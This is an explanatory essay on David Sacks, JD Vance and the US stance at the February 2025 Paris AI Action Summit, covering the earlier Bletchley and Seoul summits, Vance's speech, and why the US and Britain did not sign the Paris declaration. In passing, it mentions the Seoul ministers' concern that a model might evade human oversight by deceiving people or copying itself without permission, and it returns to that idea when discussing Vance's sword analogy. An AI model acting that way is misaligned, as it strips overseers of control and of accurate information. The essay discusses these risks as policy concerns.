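# David Sacks and the US Position at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

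## What was the Paris AI Action Summit, and who went for the United States?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. It was the third in a series that the United Kingdom had begun fifteen months earlier. The summit was also the second Trump administration's first major international appearance on AI. JD Vance, a former senator and venture capitalist who had been vice president for three weeks, led the American delegation and gave a speech that put AI's opportunities ahead of its safety. The United States and the United Kingdom then declined to sign the closing statement, the Paris declaration. President Trump's AI adviser was David Sacks, a technology investor who held the new White House post of special adviser for AI and crypto and whom the press called the "AI czar".

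### Bletchley and Seoul

The summit series began with a focus on AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including misuse and loss of human control. The first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, took place at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the aim as finding next steps for "the safe development of frontier AI", where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

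The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because someone misuses them or because people fail to keep them under control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, support an international research network, and write domestic policies in proportion to the risk, with safety tests and more openness from developers.

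These promises were loose enough that a later American government could abandon them all without breaking any rule. The signatories said they would act "as appropriate", allowed that national approaches might differ, and endorsed a "pro-innovation" style of regulation in the same document.

Governments also took a more concrete step in the same months by setting up AI safety institutes, which test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Britain launched the first in the run-up to Bletchley to give the state its own capacity for safety testing and research, a minister told the UK Parliament. The United States set up its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a technical agency of the Commerce Department. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy in charge of the Paris summit, explained the basic method on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). A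 model produces its answers statistically, and they vary from one attempt to the next, so testers ask it a set of questions and check whether the answers are acceptable. She compared this to drug trials, where doctors can establish that a medicine works without always knowing how. Neither institute was a regulator or could forbid a company to release a model.

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit, a largely virtual meeting in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. It went into more detail than Bletchley had, and the United States endorsed all three resulting texts, which the Australian Department of Industry collected in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported creating more safety institutes. In an annex, they described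 how the institutes might cooperate, for instance by sharing information about models and building tests together.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement the next day, which is the most specific thing the United States agreed to at either meeting. It describes two severe risks: that a model might give real help to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon, and that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to define the thresholds at which such risks would be severe unless somebody reduced them, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a matching promise to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their own models.

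### France changes the subject

The French hosts had planned a different kind of summit well before the American election. South Korea had already left "safety" out of its summit's name. In their Seoul declaration of 21 May 2024, leaders called the next meeting "the upcoming AI Action Summit", more than five months before Trump won his second term.

Bouverot explained the reasons in her podcast interview that July. She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from taking the initiative. After two summits, she also wanted concrete results, and she saw no need for more voluntary commitments, only for a review of the old ones. She doubted that talk of frontier models meant much to citizens around the world, and thought it better to discuss how AI could detect cancers or change education.

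Pouget (2024) wrote in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the French government had "deprioritized" the dangers that the Bletchley summit focused on. A report by France's AI commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, largely dismissed those dangers as hype. It suggested that talk of risk was helping to justify barriers to entry that would leave AI in the hands of the dominant companies, most of them American. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. France had a competitor to protect, the start-up Mistral, and had nearly sunk the European Union's AI Act while trying to weaken its restrictions on powerful models.

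The summit's programme had five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. What remained of the Bletchley agenda came under "trust", and Neuillé (2025) observed in *From Safety To Action* that it was no longer the central pillar. The first question listed in an Élysée briefing of 7 February, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2025), was how to "massively develop" AI technologies and uses in every country. China Daily (2025) reported that Bouverot opened the summit on 10 February by calling for a move "from science fiction to the real world". Vance spoke the following morning.

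France also wanted a large attendance. CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, and remarked that the summit's size made consensus much harder but helped France attract investment. On the eve of the summit, Macron announced 109 billion euros for AI in France over the next few years and compared it, in proportion to the size of the country, with Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar American data-centre project. His office expected 20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield and perhaps as much as 50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, according to Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France*. Most of the total was for data centres, as SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) noted. The total represented announced plans, a good part of them from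 foreign investors, rather than 109 billion euros of French government spending.

Macron also promised lighter rules. He told the audience that Europe would "simplify" its approach because "we have to resynchronize with the rest of the world". DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) interprets this remark as a sign of how far European leaders had moved since the Bletchley summit.

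France had not dropped safety altogether. In January 2025 it created INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and security. *Make France an AI Powerhouse* (2025), a Business France brochure for investors, advertised that INESIA would join the international network of safety institutes. Some side events in Paris dealt with loss of human control, but the sessions in the main hall did not.

### Three weeks in Washington

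In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at a fraction of the cost. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, said the breakthrough had intensified the summit's focus on geopolitical competition (Stanford HAI, *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape*, 2025).

On 20 January 2025, the day of his inauguration, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Biden had signed it on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Among other things, it required American AI companies to report to the government, and American providers of computing power to tell it when foreign customers trained powerful models. Trump revoked the order through The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists it among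 78 revoked orders and actions. Trump's stated reasons there concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI.

The reasons came three days later, in a short second order, which the Federal Register printed as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It makes it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The practical instructions are these:

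- Three White House officials, the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser, had 180 days to deliver a plan for reaching that goal. This became the AI Action Plan.
- The same three were to review at once everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and pick out whatever might stand in the way of the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose to do so.
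- The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two of its memoranda to fit the new policy.

The word "safe" occurs once in the second order, in the title of the Biden order under review. Neither of Trump's orders mentions the AI Safety Institute or withdraws from the commitments the United States made at Bletchley and Seoul, and the country was still a signatory to both when Vance flew to Paris. At that time, three officials were reviewing domestic work from the same period and had more than five months left to write a replacement.

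France and the United States now agreed on a good deal. The French AI commission had attacked the reporting rule for foreign customers as an attempt to slow AI development abroad and reinforce American domination, and Trump had now revoked the order that contained it. Both governments wanted investment and light rules, and both were tired of hearing about catastrophe. But their reasons were incompatible. France distrusted the safety agenda because it might entrench American companies, while the new American policy explicitly sought American dominance. I think this conflict explains more of the friction in Paris than any disagreement about safety does.

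### The delegation

A few days before the summit, Reuters reported in *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) that Vance would lead the American delegation. Lynne Parker, principal deputy director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sriram Krishnan, the office's senior policy adviser for AI, would go with him. A spokesperson for the office confirmed both names.

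Three anonymous sources, two close to the planning and a third who had been briefed on it, told Reuters that no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute would attend. The sources also said the administration had scrapped plans to send officials from the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security, including the institute's representatives. The institute and the two departments did not comment before publication.

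Reuters gave no reason for the cancellations, which may have had mundane causes in an administration three weeks old. At the Seoul summit, the United States had promised cooperation between safety institutes, including shared tests and findings. As a result of the cancellations, the people who would have to do that work stayed home. The officials who did go came from the White House, where the new policy was taking shape.

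Vance spent most of February 11 on diplomacy. The reporter David Sanger (2025) kept running notes for the rest of the press in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*. Sanger reported that Vance entered the Grand Palais shortly before ten, listened to Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and took the stage at 10:50. Vance then had lunch with Macron and afterward met with the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and with Modi.

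Vance's office listed the Americans in the meeting with von der Leyen as his chief of staff, his national security adviser, the embassy's chargé d'affaires, a State Department official for Europe and two notetakers. Sacks, Parker and Krishnan are not on the list. Being left off it is weak evidence that someone was not in Paris, because Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, heard Parker speak at an American Embassy event during the summit. Reuters also did not include Sacks among the expected attendees.

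## What did Vance say about AI safety?

Vance said little about AI safety, and most of it was dismissive. He spoke for fifteen and a half minutes and used the word "safety" five times, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Once he said that he had not come to talk about safety, once he said that worrying about it would not win the future, and twice he questioned why large companies ask for safety rules. The fifth time, near the end, he said he was not rejecting every safety concern. He did not mention biological weapons, loss of human control or the AI Safety Institute.

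### The speech

After thanking Macron for dinner the night before, Vance announced his subject: "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." Safety, he remarked, had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago". He thought that meetings about new technology were often too self-conscious and too averse to risk, and that AI called for the opposite. He then made four points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, and the United States would be the partner of choice for other countries.
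- Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool of authoritarian censorship.
- The administration would keep to a "pro-worker growth path", so that AI created jobs in the United States.

Vance attached conditions to the offer of partnership. He said the administration would ensure that companies built the most powerful AI systems in the United States with American chips. Other countries could follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations", but he had heard that some were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and he said America "cannot and will not accept" this.

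Vance criticized the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which he said policed "so-called misinformation". He accepted that a government should protect children from online predators, but not that it should keep adults from seeing opinions it considers false. He also said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened small firms with endless compliance costs, and that some had blocked European users as a result.

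The most quoted sentence of Vance's speech came seven minutes in, during a passage about energy. He had just said that the AI industry needed reliable power and good semiconductors, while friendly countries were losing their industry and driving power stations off their grids. He then said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. The sentence was part of an argument about industrial policy, which softens it a little. But Vance still chose to contrast safety with construction, and the contrast is false, since a country can build a power station and test a model in the same year.

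Vance then turned to bias, and recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. He said countries that bought these regimes' subsidised cameras and 5G equipment were chaining themselves to "an authoritarian master". Sanger counted several warnings to China in the speech, though Vance never named the country.

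Vance closed by describing how, the day before, he had held the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He said such weapons are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. If countries held themselves back on AI, he argued, they would change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. This did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he said, "but focus matters". He did not say which concerns should stay or who should deal with them.

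### In the hall

Vance apparently left before Ursula von der Leyen gave the European reply, according to a journalist from the French channel TF1 cited by Brussels Signal (2025). Sanger's notes fit this timing. Vance started at 10:50 and would have finished shortly after 11:05, and by 11:16 the reporters travelling with him were moving on to the Élysée.

heise online's *AI summit in Paris* describes Vance's speech as "incendiary" and says it changed the mood in the Grand Palais, but adds that von der Leyen did not respond to it in hers and spoke instead about European investment in AI "gigafactories". She did say that AI "has to be safe" and promised to "cut red tape", according to the Associated Press report printed in the Los Angeles Times as *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. When the two met that afternoon, she praised Vance's optimism.

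The evening before, Vance had also left the official dinner just before Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing spoke, Worldcrunch reported. Both exits look like snubs, though Vance's schedule could explain either.

### Would early rules stop a young industry?

Vance's first argument against safety rules was that AI could bring an industrial revolution on the scale of the steam engine, but heavy rules now could prevent it. He argued that such a revolution depends on innovators who take risks, and that overregulation deters them.

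Vance's supporters point to Europe as evidence. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may try new things without first asking a regulator. It attributes Europe's shortage of leading technology companies to layers of restrictive rules and presents Vance's speech as an invitation to change course. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, likewise calls Vance's vision more innovative than the EU's and quotes his caveat about safety as part of it.

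The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, supported Vance but took a more moderate position. Its policy director, Richards (2025), asked for rules that are proportionate to risk and rely mainly on existing laws. Richards was less worried about the EU than about Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia, where legislators were considering European-style AI laws, and wanted Congress to set a single national strategy. Relying on existing laws is a serious alternative to new regulation, since fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. But such laws mostly punish harm after it happens, which works better for fraud than for a catastrophe.

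Vance's argument is weakest in its use of the word "excessive", because everyone opposes excessive regulation and the dispute is about which rules are excessive. Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, found Vance's core message "not unreasonable" but pointed out that good regulation can help innovation by enforcing standards and building public trust. Mannes also noted that the United States regulates medicines more firmly than the EU does, which contradicts the simple story that Europe regulates and America innovates. Biden's executive order on AI is a more direct counterexample. It included reporting duties and was in force for almost fifteen months, yet Vance could still call the United States "the leader in AI" afterward. But the order was light, so it isn't evidence about the effects of heavier laws.

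The two European laws that Vance named also provide little support for his argument. The GDPR may well show that compliance costs can drive small firms out of a market. But it governs personal data, and the Digital Services Act governs online platforms. Neither was written to stop an advanced model from helping someone make a weapon. The EU law that covers powerful models is the AI Act, which had taken effect in August 2024 and which Vance never mentioned by name.

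Vance said that more than half of the roughly 700 billion dollars the world would spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States, and he credited America's "open regulatory environment". He gave no source for the estimate and did not say what counts as spending on AI. For scale, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported court testimony by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman that the company would spend 50 billion dollars on computing power in 2026. That is a fourteenth of Vance's total, from one company, for one kind of expense, two years earlier. His forecast therefore looks attainable and perhaps too low, although one company's spending cannot settle the question and Brockman's figure does not measure the American share. Even a correct forecast would not show that light regulation attracted the money.

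### Do incumbents ask for rules that protect them?

Vance next said that the people who demand regulation most aggressively very often have "an incumbent advantage in the market". When a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. The French AI commission had raised the same worry about regulatory capture.

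The investor Naval Ravikant made the point more sharply that week on the podcast *All-In*. In the machine-generated transcript, published as Speak AI's *JD Vance’s AI Speech, Techno-Optimists vs Doomers, Tariffs, AI Court Cases*, he grants that the leading companies sincerely believe in the dangers but thinks they have a motive to believe. He finds it odd that they describe AI as too dangerous for open-source developers yet safe enough for one private company to own.

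Vance raises a good question, but it is not enough reason to reject safety rules, because a rule that helps incumbents can also help the public. Strict hygiene rules, for example, may suit a large food company better than a small one, but they still prevent poisoning. To judge a safety rule, a legislator has to look at what it costs, whether it exempts small developers, and whether it reduces the danger.

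It is also doubtful that the big companies were asking for much regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, insists that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had vehemently opposed all the relevant regulations, in public and in private. Outsiders cannot check what the companies said in private, but when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about regulation at the summit, he told Sky News that the Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times.

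In *Emergency blog post*, Brundage shared some of Vance's suspicion, and had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. But he noted that large companies are not the only ones warning of serious risk, and mentioned an international scientific report that seemed well protected from industry influence. He added that company leaders raised the alarm even though they had little to gain from doing so under the Trump administration.

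Vance has kept using the argument. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse". *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that he told the laboratories the same month not to build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation. This version accuses the companies of hypocrisy as well as greed. The charge may be fair, but it works against his conclusion, because if the companies are building something dangerous, their hypocrisy is no reason to leave it unregulated.

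Vance also said in Paris that the administration would "ensure" that American AI systems were free of ideological bias. To guarantee how models behave, a government needs some power over the companies that make them, and Vance objected to that power when the subject was safety. Leaving the companies alone has not produced the result he wanted either. *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (WebIndia123, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he was still complaining that the makers of nearly every major model build secular and progressive views into its answers.

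### Will rivals wait?

In Paris, Vance only hinted at the argument from competition. He made it openly on X in the days around the summit, in a reply about the supposed "civil war" between the populists and the technology investors in Trump's coalition. He called the quarrel "overstated", which *Can JD Vance Bridge the Tech-MAGA Divide?* (2025) also reports. On AI, he wrote that the risks were either overstated or "difficult to avoid". He named consumer fraud as one of his real concerns about safety, but wrote that it would be "much worse" if a peer nation were six months ahead of the United States. Speak AI's transcript of *All-In* includes the post, which a host read aloud.

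The argument has three premises: a rival with a six-month lead would do more harm than AI's own risks, safety rules would slow American companies down, and rivals would not slow down with them. The conclusion is that the United States should not adopt such rules.

There is a reasonable case for the last premise. David Friedberg, another of the podcast's hosts, argued that people who have a lot worry more about losing it than about gaining more. Income per head is about $82,000 in the United States and $12,600 in China, so he expects China to be more eager for AI's benefits and less inclined to hold back. The R Street Institute adds that if regulation cripples Western companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap, harming free speech and privacy as well as the economy.

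Some safety rules would slow AI development more than others, and Vance's own estimates suggest that the US could tolerate a short delay. In an undated interview with Blaze Media, he called six months "a lifetime" in AI and warned against anyone who claims that America is far ahead. Yet he put the American lead over China in critical hardware at "probably 12 months, maybe two years". If that is right, a test that delays a model by a few weeks will not give China a six-month advantage, though a rule that delays every model by a year might. The argument therefore counts much more against rules that cause long delays than against safety rules in general.

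The phrase "difficult to avoid" also needs more explanation than a short post could give. If a danger will arrive whatever the United States does, American restraint is pointless, but preparation becomes more urgent.

### What he left unanswered

Vance's omission of other risks is clearest in his comparison of AI to Lafayette's sword, which covers only the danger of AI in the wrong hands. If that were the only danger, the remedy would be to arm the right people and disarm the others. Vance took this risk quite seriously. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities that "threaten all of our people". Brundage, who was in Paris for an event on AI security, found this heartening.

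But at Bletchley and Seoul the United States had also agreed that people might lose control of an advanced model. A sword does not escape its owner's control, deceive him or copy itself. If a model can do these things, it is dangerous even in American hands, so winning the race does not remove the danger. Vance left this risk out of his speech without arguing that it was impossible or unlikely.

Some people think Vance was right. A commentary in Tech Policy Press welcomed a summit that had largely ignored "far-fetched risks". Brundage read the speech generously, suggesting that Vance might accept very light rules aimed only at the most extreme dangers, provided that large companies did not write them. This interpretation is consistent with the closing caveat, but nothing in the speech requires it.

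Vance was equally sure about jobs. He told the summit that AI "will never replace human beings", and he expected it to raise workers' wages. thezvi replied that it was already replacing some translators, and Brundage, who had helped build a team working on the question, wrote that there was no plan to secure the outcome Vance described. Sixteen months later, in The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on labour. By December 2026 Vance himself was warning that AI could cause extreme inequality and turn Americans into wage slaves, according to *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026) from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

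His views on safety have changed less. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he still dismissed the fear that AI might seize nuclear weapons and unleash killer robots, but warned that the most powerful models already posed significant cybersecurity risks. The rest of the administration had recognized those risks by May, after Anthropic's model Mythos proved very good at finding ways to break into software. Officials were then discussing a government review of new models before release, Platformer reported, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to theirs. The Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute would do the testing.

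## Why did the United States and Britain not sign, and how did safety advocates react?

By the afternoon of 11 February, a few hours after Vance's speech, it was clear that neither the United States nor Britain had signed the Paris declaration. The British government explained its reasons that day and has barely changed its wording since. The US government gave no reasons at the time, so accounts of its objections rely on unnamed sources. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had urged countries not to sign because it thought the text was far too weak.

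### What the declaration contained

The newsletter article Transformer's *Leaked* includes a full draft dated 30 January, which differs little from the final version. It lists six priorities:

- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- innovation, without a few companies dominating the market
- good effects on jobs and working life
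- AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet"
- more international cooperation on governance

Only a few actions accompanied these priorities. A group of founding members launched a platform for "public interest AI" to support shared data, models and technical help. The signatories welcomed an International Energy Agency observatory on AI's energy use. The agency's head set 10 April as its launch date, according to Climate Action. The signatories also wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs, and repeated a promise from the United Nations' Global Digital Compact to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel.

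The statement was not binding. A week before the summit, as EU governments prepared to approve it, officials classed it as a non-binding instrument in the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025).

The draft contains almost nothing about the dangers of advanced AI. The word "risks" occurs once, in a promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, the risk of misinformation). One sentence commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The draft does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control. Transformer found in it neither the risk thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul nor a roadmap for developing them.

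### Who signed

Reports differ on the number of signatories, mostly because they count different things. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025), in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, counted 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union. The Press Association, in the Jersey Evening Post's *Refusal to sign AI declaration*, counted 57 countries plus the Vatican and the two unions. Both counts total 60, which the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives as the number of countries.

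A few more countries probably signed late. Macron said countries could still join in the hours after the summit, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, while Climate Action later counted 61 countries plus the two unions, 63 in total.

China signed, and heise online reported that several close American allies did too, including Japan, Australia and Canada. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused to sign by the end of the day, but he did not name them. Signing gave China a small diplomatic advantage over the United States but committed it to very little.

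### Why Washington refused

Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* noted that the United States did not immediately explain why it had not signed. The best-sourced account of its reasons is a Financial Times report, reposted by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. An official from a signatory country who was present for the negotiations told the newspaper that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. The official presumably meant passages like the declaration's sixth priority, on international governance.

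The Times, in an article reposted as Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, reported another objection. The Trump administration disliked the talk of "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed France to take such language out. The article gives no source for this. The day before, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times had reported that Washington wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. (Existential risk here means the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future.)

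These accounts are compatible, and most fit what people already knew about the administration. Trump had attacked diversity programmes and climate policy on his first day in office, and France then proposed a statement with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title. Transformer warned before the summit that such words might keep the Americans from signing.

The reported US demand to leave out existential risk is harder to explain, since the draft of 30 January did not mention it. Either the Americans had made the demand very early or they were asking France to leave out something it did not want to include. In any case, the declaration contained so little about safety that this can hardly have been why the United States did not sign.

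Vance's speech therefore only partly explains the refusal. Scholars writing in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* used the speech to explain the American decision, stressing his call to talk less about safety and more about opportunity. But France had already made that change. Vance's warning to foreign governments against regulating American companies is more useful, because it matches what the official told the Financial Times.

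### Was Britain following Washington?

The British government said that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Vallance (2025) repeated this wording in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to the House of Lords on 26 February. Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, was still using it in a letter to another peer on 24 July.

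Neither minister explained what a clearer text would have contained. The peer who questioned Vallance asked whether Britain would suggest amendments, and Vallance mentioned none in his answer. In April Baroness Kramer asked him which words the government had wanted to remove. He offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", although the government's official objection was that the text was too vague.

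Many people suspected that Britain had simply followed the United States. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington", and the Oxford scholars also saw strategic alignment. heise online mentioned reports that London saw no point in a declaration without the leading AI power and did not want to oppose the United States. None of the three named a source.

Downing Street denied that the decision was about the United States. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The prime minister's spokesperson also told journalists that they "were not aware of the US reasons or position". This is difficult to believe, because City AM reported that the American objections were already public on Monday. That day, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that Britain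 was still negotiating and called the United States an "unignorable force".

Britain's other actions and statements are better evidence of its independence than these denials. It signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it evidently had no general objection to sustainability. Kyle also said that week that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington and would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies. Britain officially complained that the declaration did too little about security and governance, whereas the Americans reportedly thought it had too much about governance. A second commentary, RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, treats Britain's refusal as a possible defence of the Bletchley legacy.

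The most likely explanation is that Britain found the text weak but would have signed it if the United States had. Governments often sign vague statements, and Britain said it agreed with much of this one. Once the United States had decided not to sign, Britain could refuse without being alone, and signing might have annoyed an ally. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that if the United States declined, Britain should "strongly consider" declining too. No published document shows that ministers reasoned this way.

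### The safety advocates' complaints

Most of the safety advocates' complaints were about France. Several of them date from before Vance spoke, when the leaked draft was already circulating.

In recommendations published on 6 February, the Future of Life Institute (2025) thanked Macron for his "personal leadership" and his "clear focus on Action". CSIS reported that the institute later found the declaration extremely vague and unambitious and called on countries not to sign it. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, described ambiguous pledges as "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration" in a column printed by the Deccan Herald. The United States did not sign, but for reasons the institute did not share. Britain's stated reasons for not signing were much closer to the institute's, and the columnist found them more sensible than the American ones.

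Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who was in Paris, told Sky News that the signatories' only proposal for achieving safety was an open and inclusive process, which he called "completely meaningless" (Carroll, 2025, *Why the UK didn't sign up to global AI agreement*). His reading of the text seems right. An inclusive process may produce fairer decisions about AI, but it doesn't establish how to test a model or when to stop training one.

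Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the draft was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Another expert, who was anonymous, wanted governments to at least declare that they would prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, was more positive. He called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public interest platform "promising", but also asked for stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

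Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. Carsten Jung, head of AI at the Institute for Public Policy Research in London, told Sky News, "This isn't science fiction." He said that AI could help hackers break into computer systems or terrorists make biological weapons, and that people could lose control of AI programs on the internet.

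By then, Bouverot could have consulted the first International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence published shortly before the summit. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, had coordinated the report, which had more than a hundred contributors. CSIS described him as "omnipresent" at the side events, where he discussed the risks of the most powerful models. But according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, discussion of the report took place in a back room, and participating organisations had to arrange sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around Paris. He thought the French had "excised" risk rather than just given it a lower priority. He wrote that the safety community had been wrong to expect France to respect the process that began at Bletchley.

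The best-known complaint came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who called the summit a "missed opportunity", as Euronews (2025) reported. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he asked for "greater focus and urgency" on three matters: keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI, and the coming economic upheaval. He was not simply asking for a return to Bletchley, since his first concern, keeping democracies ahead, was close to Vance's own.

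He was blunter a few weeks later on the podcast *Hard Fork*, where he said that people would look back in 2026 and 2027 and "some people are going to look like fools" (transcribed in Reece, 2025). He did not name anyone. His warning has proved fairly accurate, at least for the Trump administration. By May 2026, its officials were discussing government reviews of new models before release.

Some safety advocates criticized Vance. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the speech a "broadside" against countries that wanted burdensome rules, and thezvi called the meeting an "Anti-Safety Summit". But many people in AI liked the speech. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford told The Times it was the "most forceful" speech about AI's opportunities she had heard in over a decade of listening to heads of state.

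Vance's speech on 11 February cannot have caused the declaration to omit catastrophic risk, because the draft of 30 January already omitted it. American officials may have pressed for the omission in private before then. But Bouverot had been saying since the previous July that talk of safety focused too much on risk, so France hardly needed persuading.

### Was a vague declaration any loss?

If the declaration was as empty as its critics believed, there may be little reason to regret the missing signatures. Bradley told Transformer that it contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and lacked concrete commitments on technical research or government testing. Benedict Macon-Cooney, chief policy strategist at the Tony Blair Institute, told The Times that only "practical action" mattered now. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, "cautiously" welcomed Britain's refusal, partly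 because it hoped to work closely with American partners, according to the BBC. Companies also kept some earlier promises without the declaration. CSIS found that many of those that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so, though none presented its framework at the main event.

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further and argued that large summits had become the wrong place for this work. He thought returning the next one to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because mixing extreme risks with diversity, inclusion and economic growth would confuse the issues and weaken the results. He proposed separate talks on the security of the most advanced models. The American and British institutes would test models together before release and later bring in allies, and a country such as Singapore could help with China. Cooperation might start with attacks on infrastructure and large-scale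 fraud, since every major power is vulnerable to these. He expected the Trump administration to accept this more easily than broad regulation.

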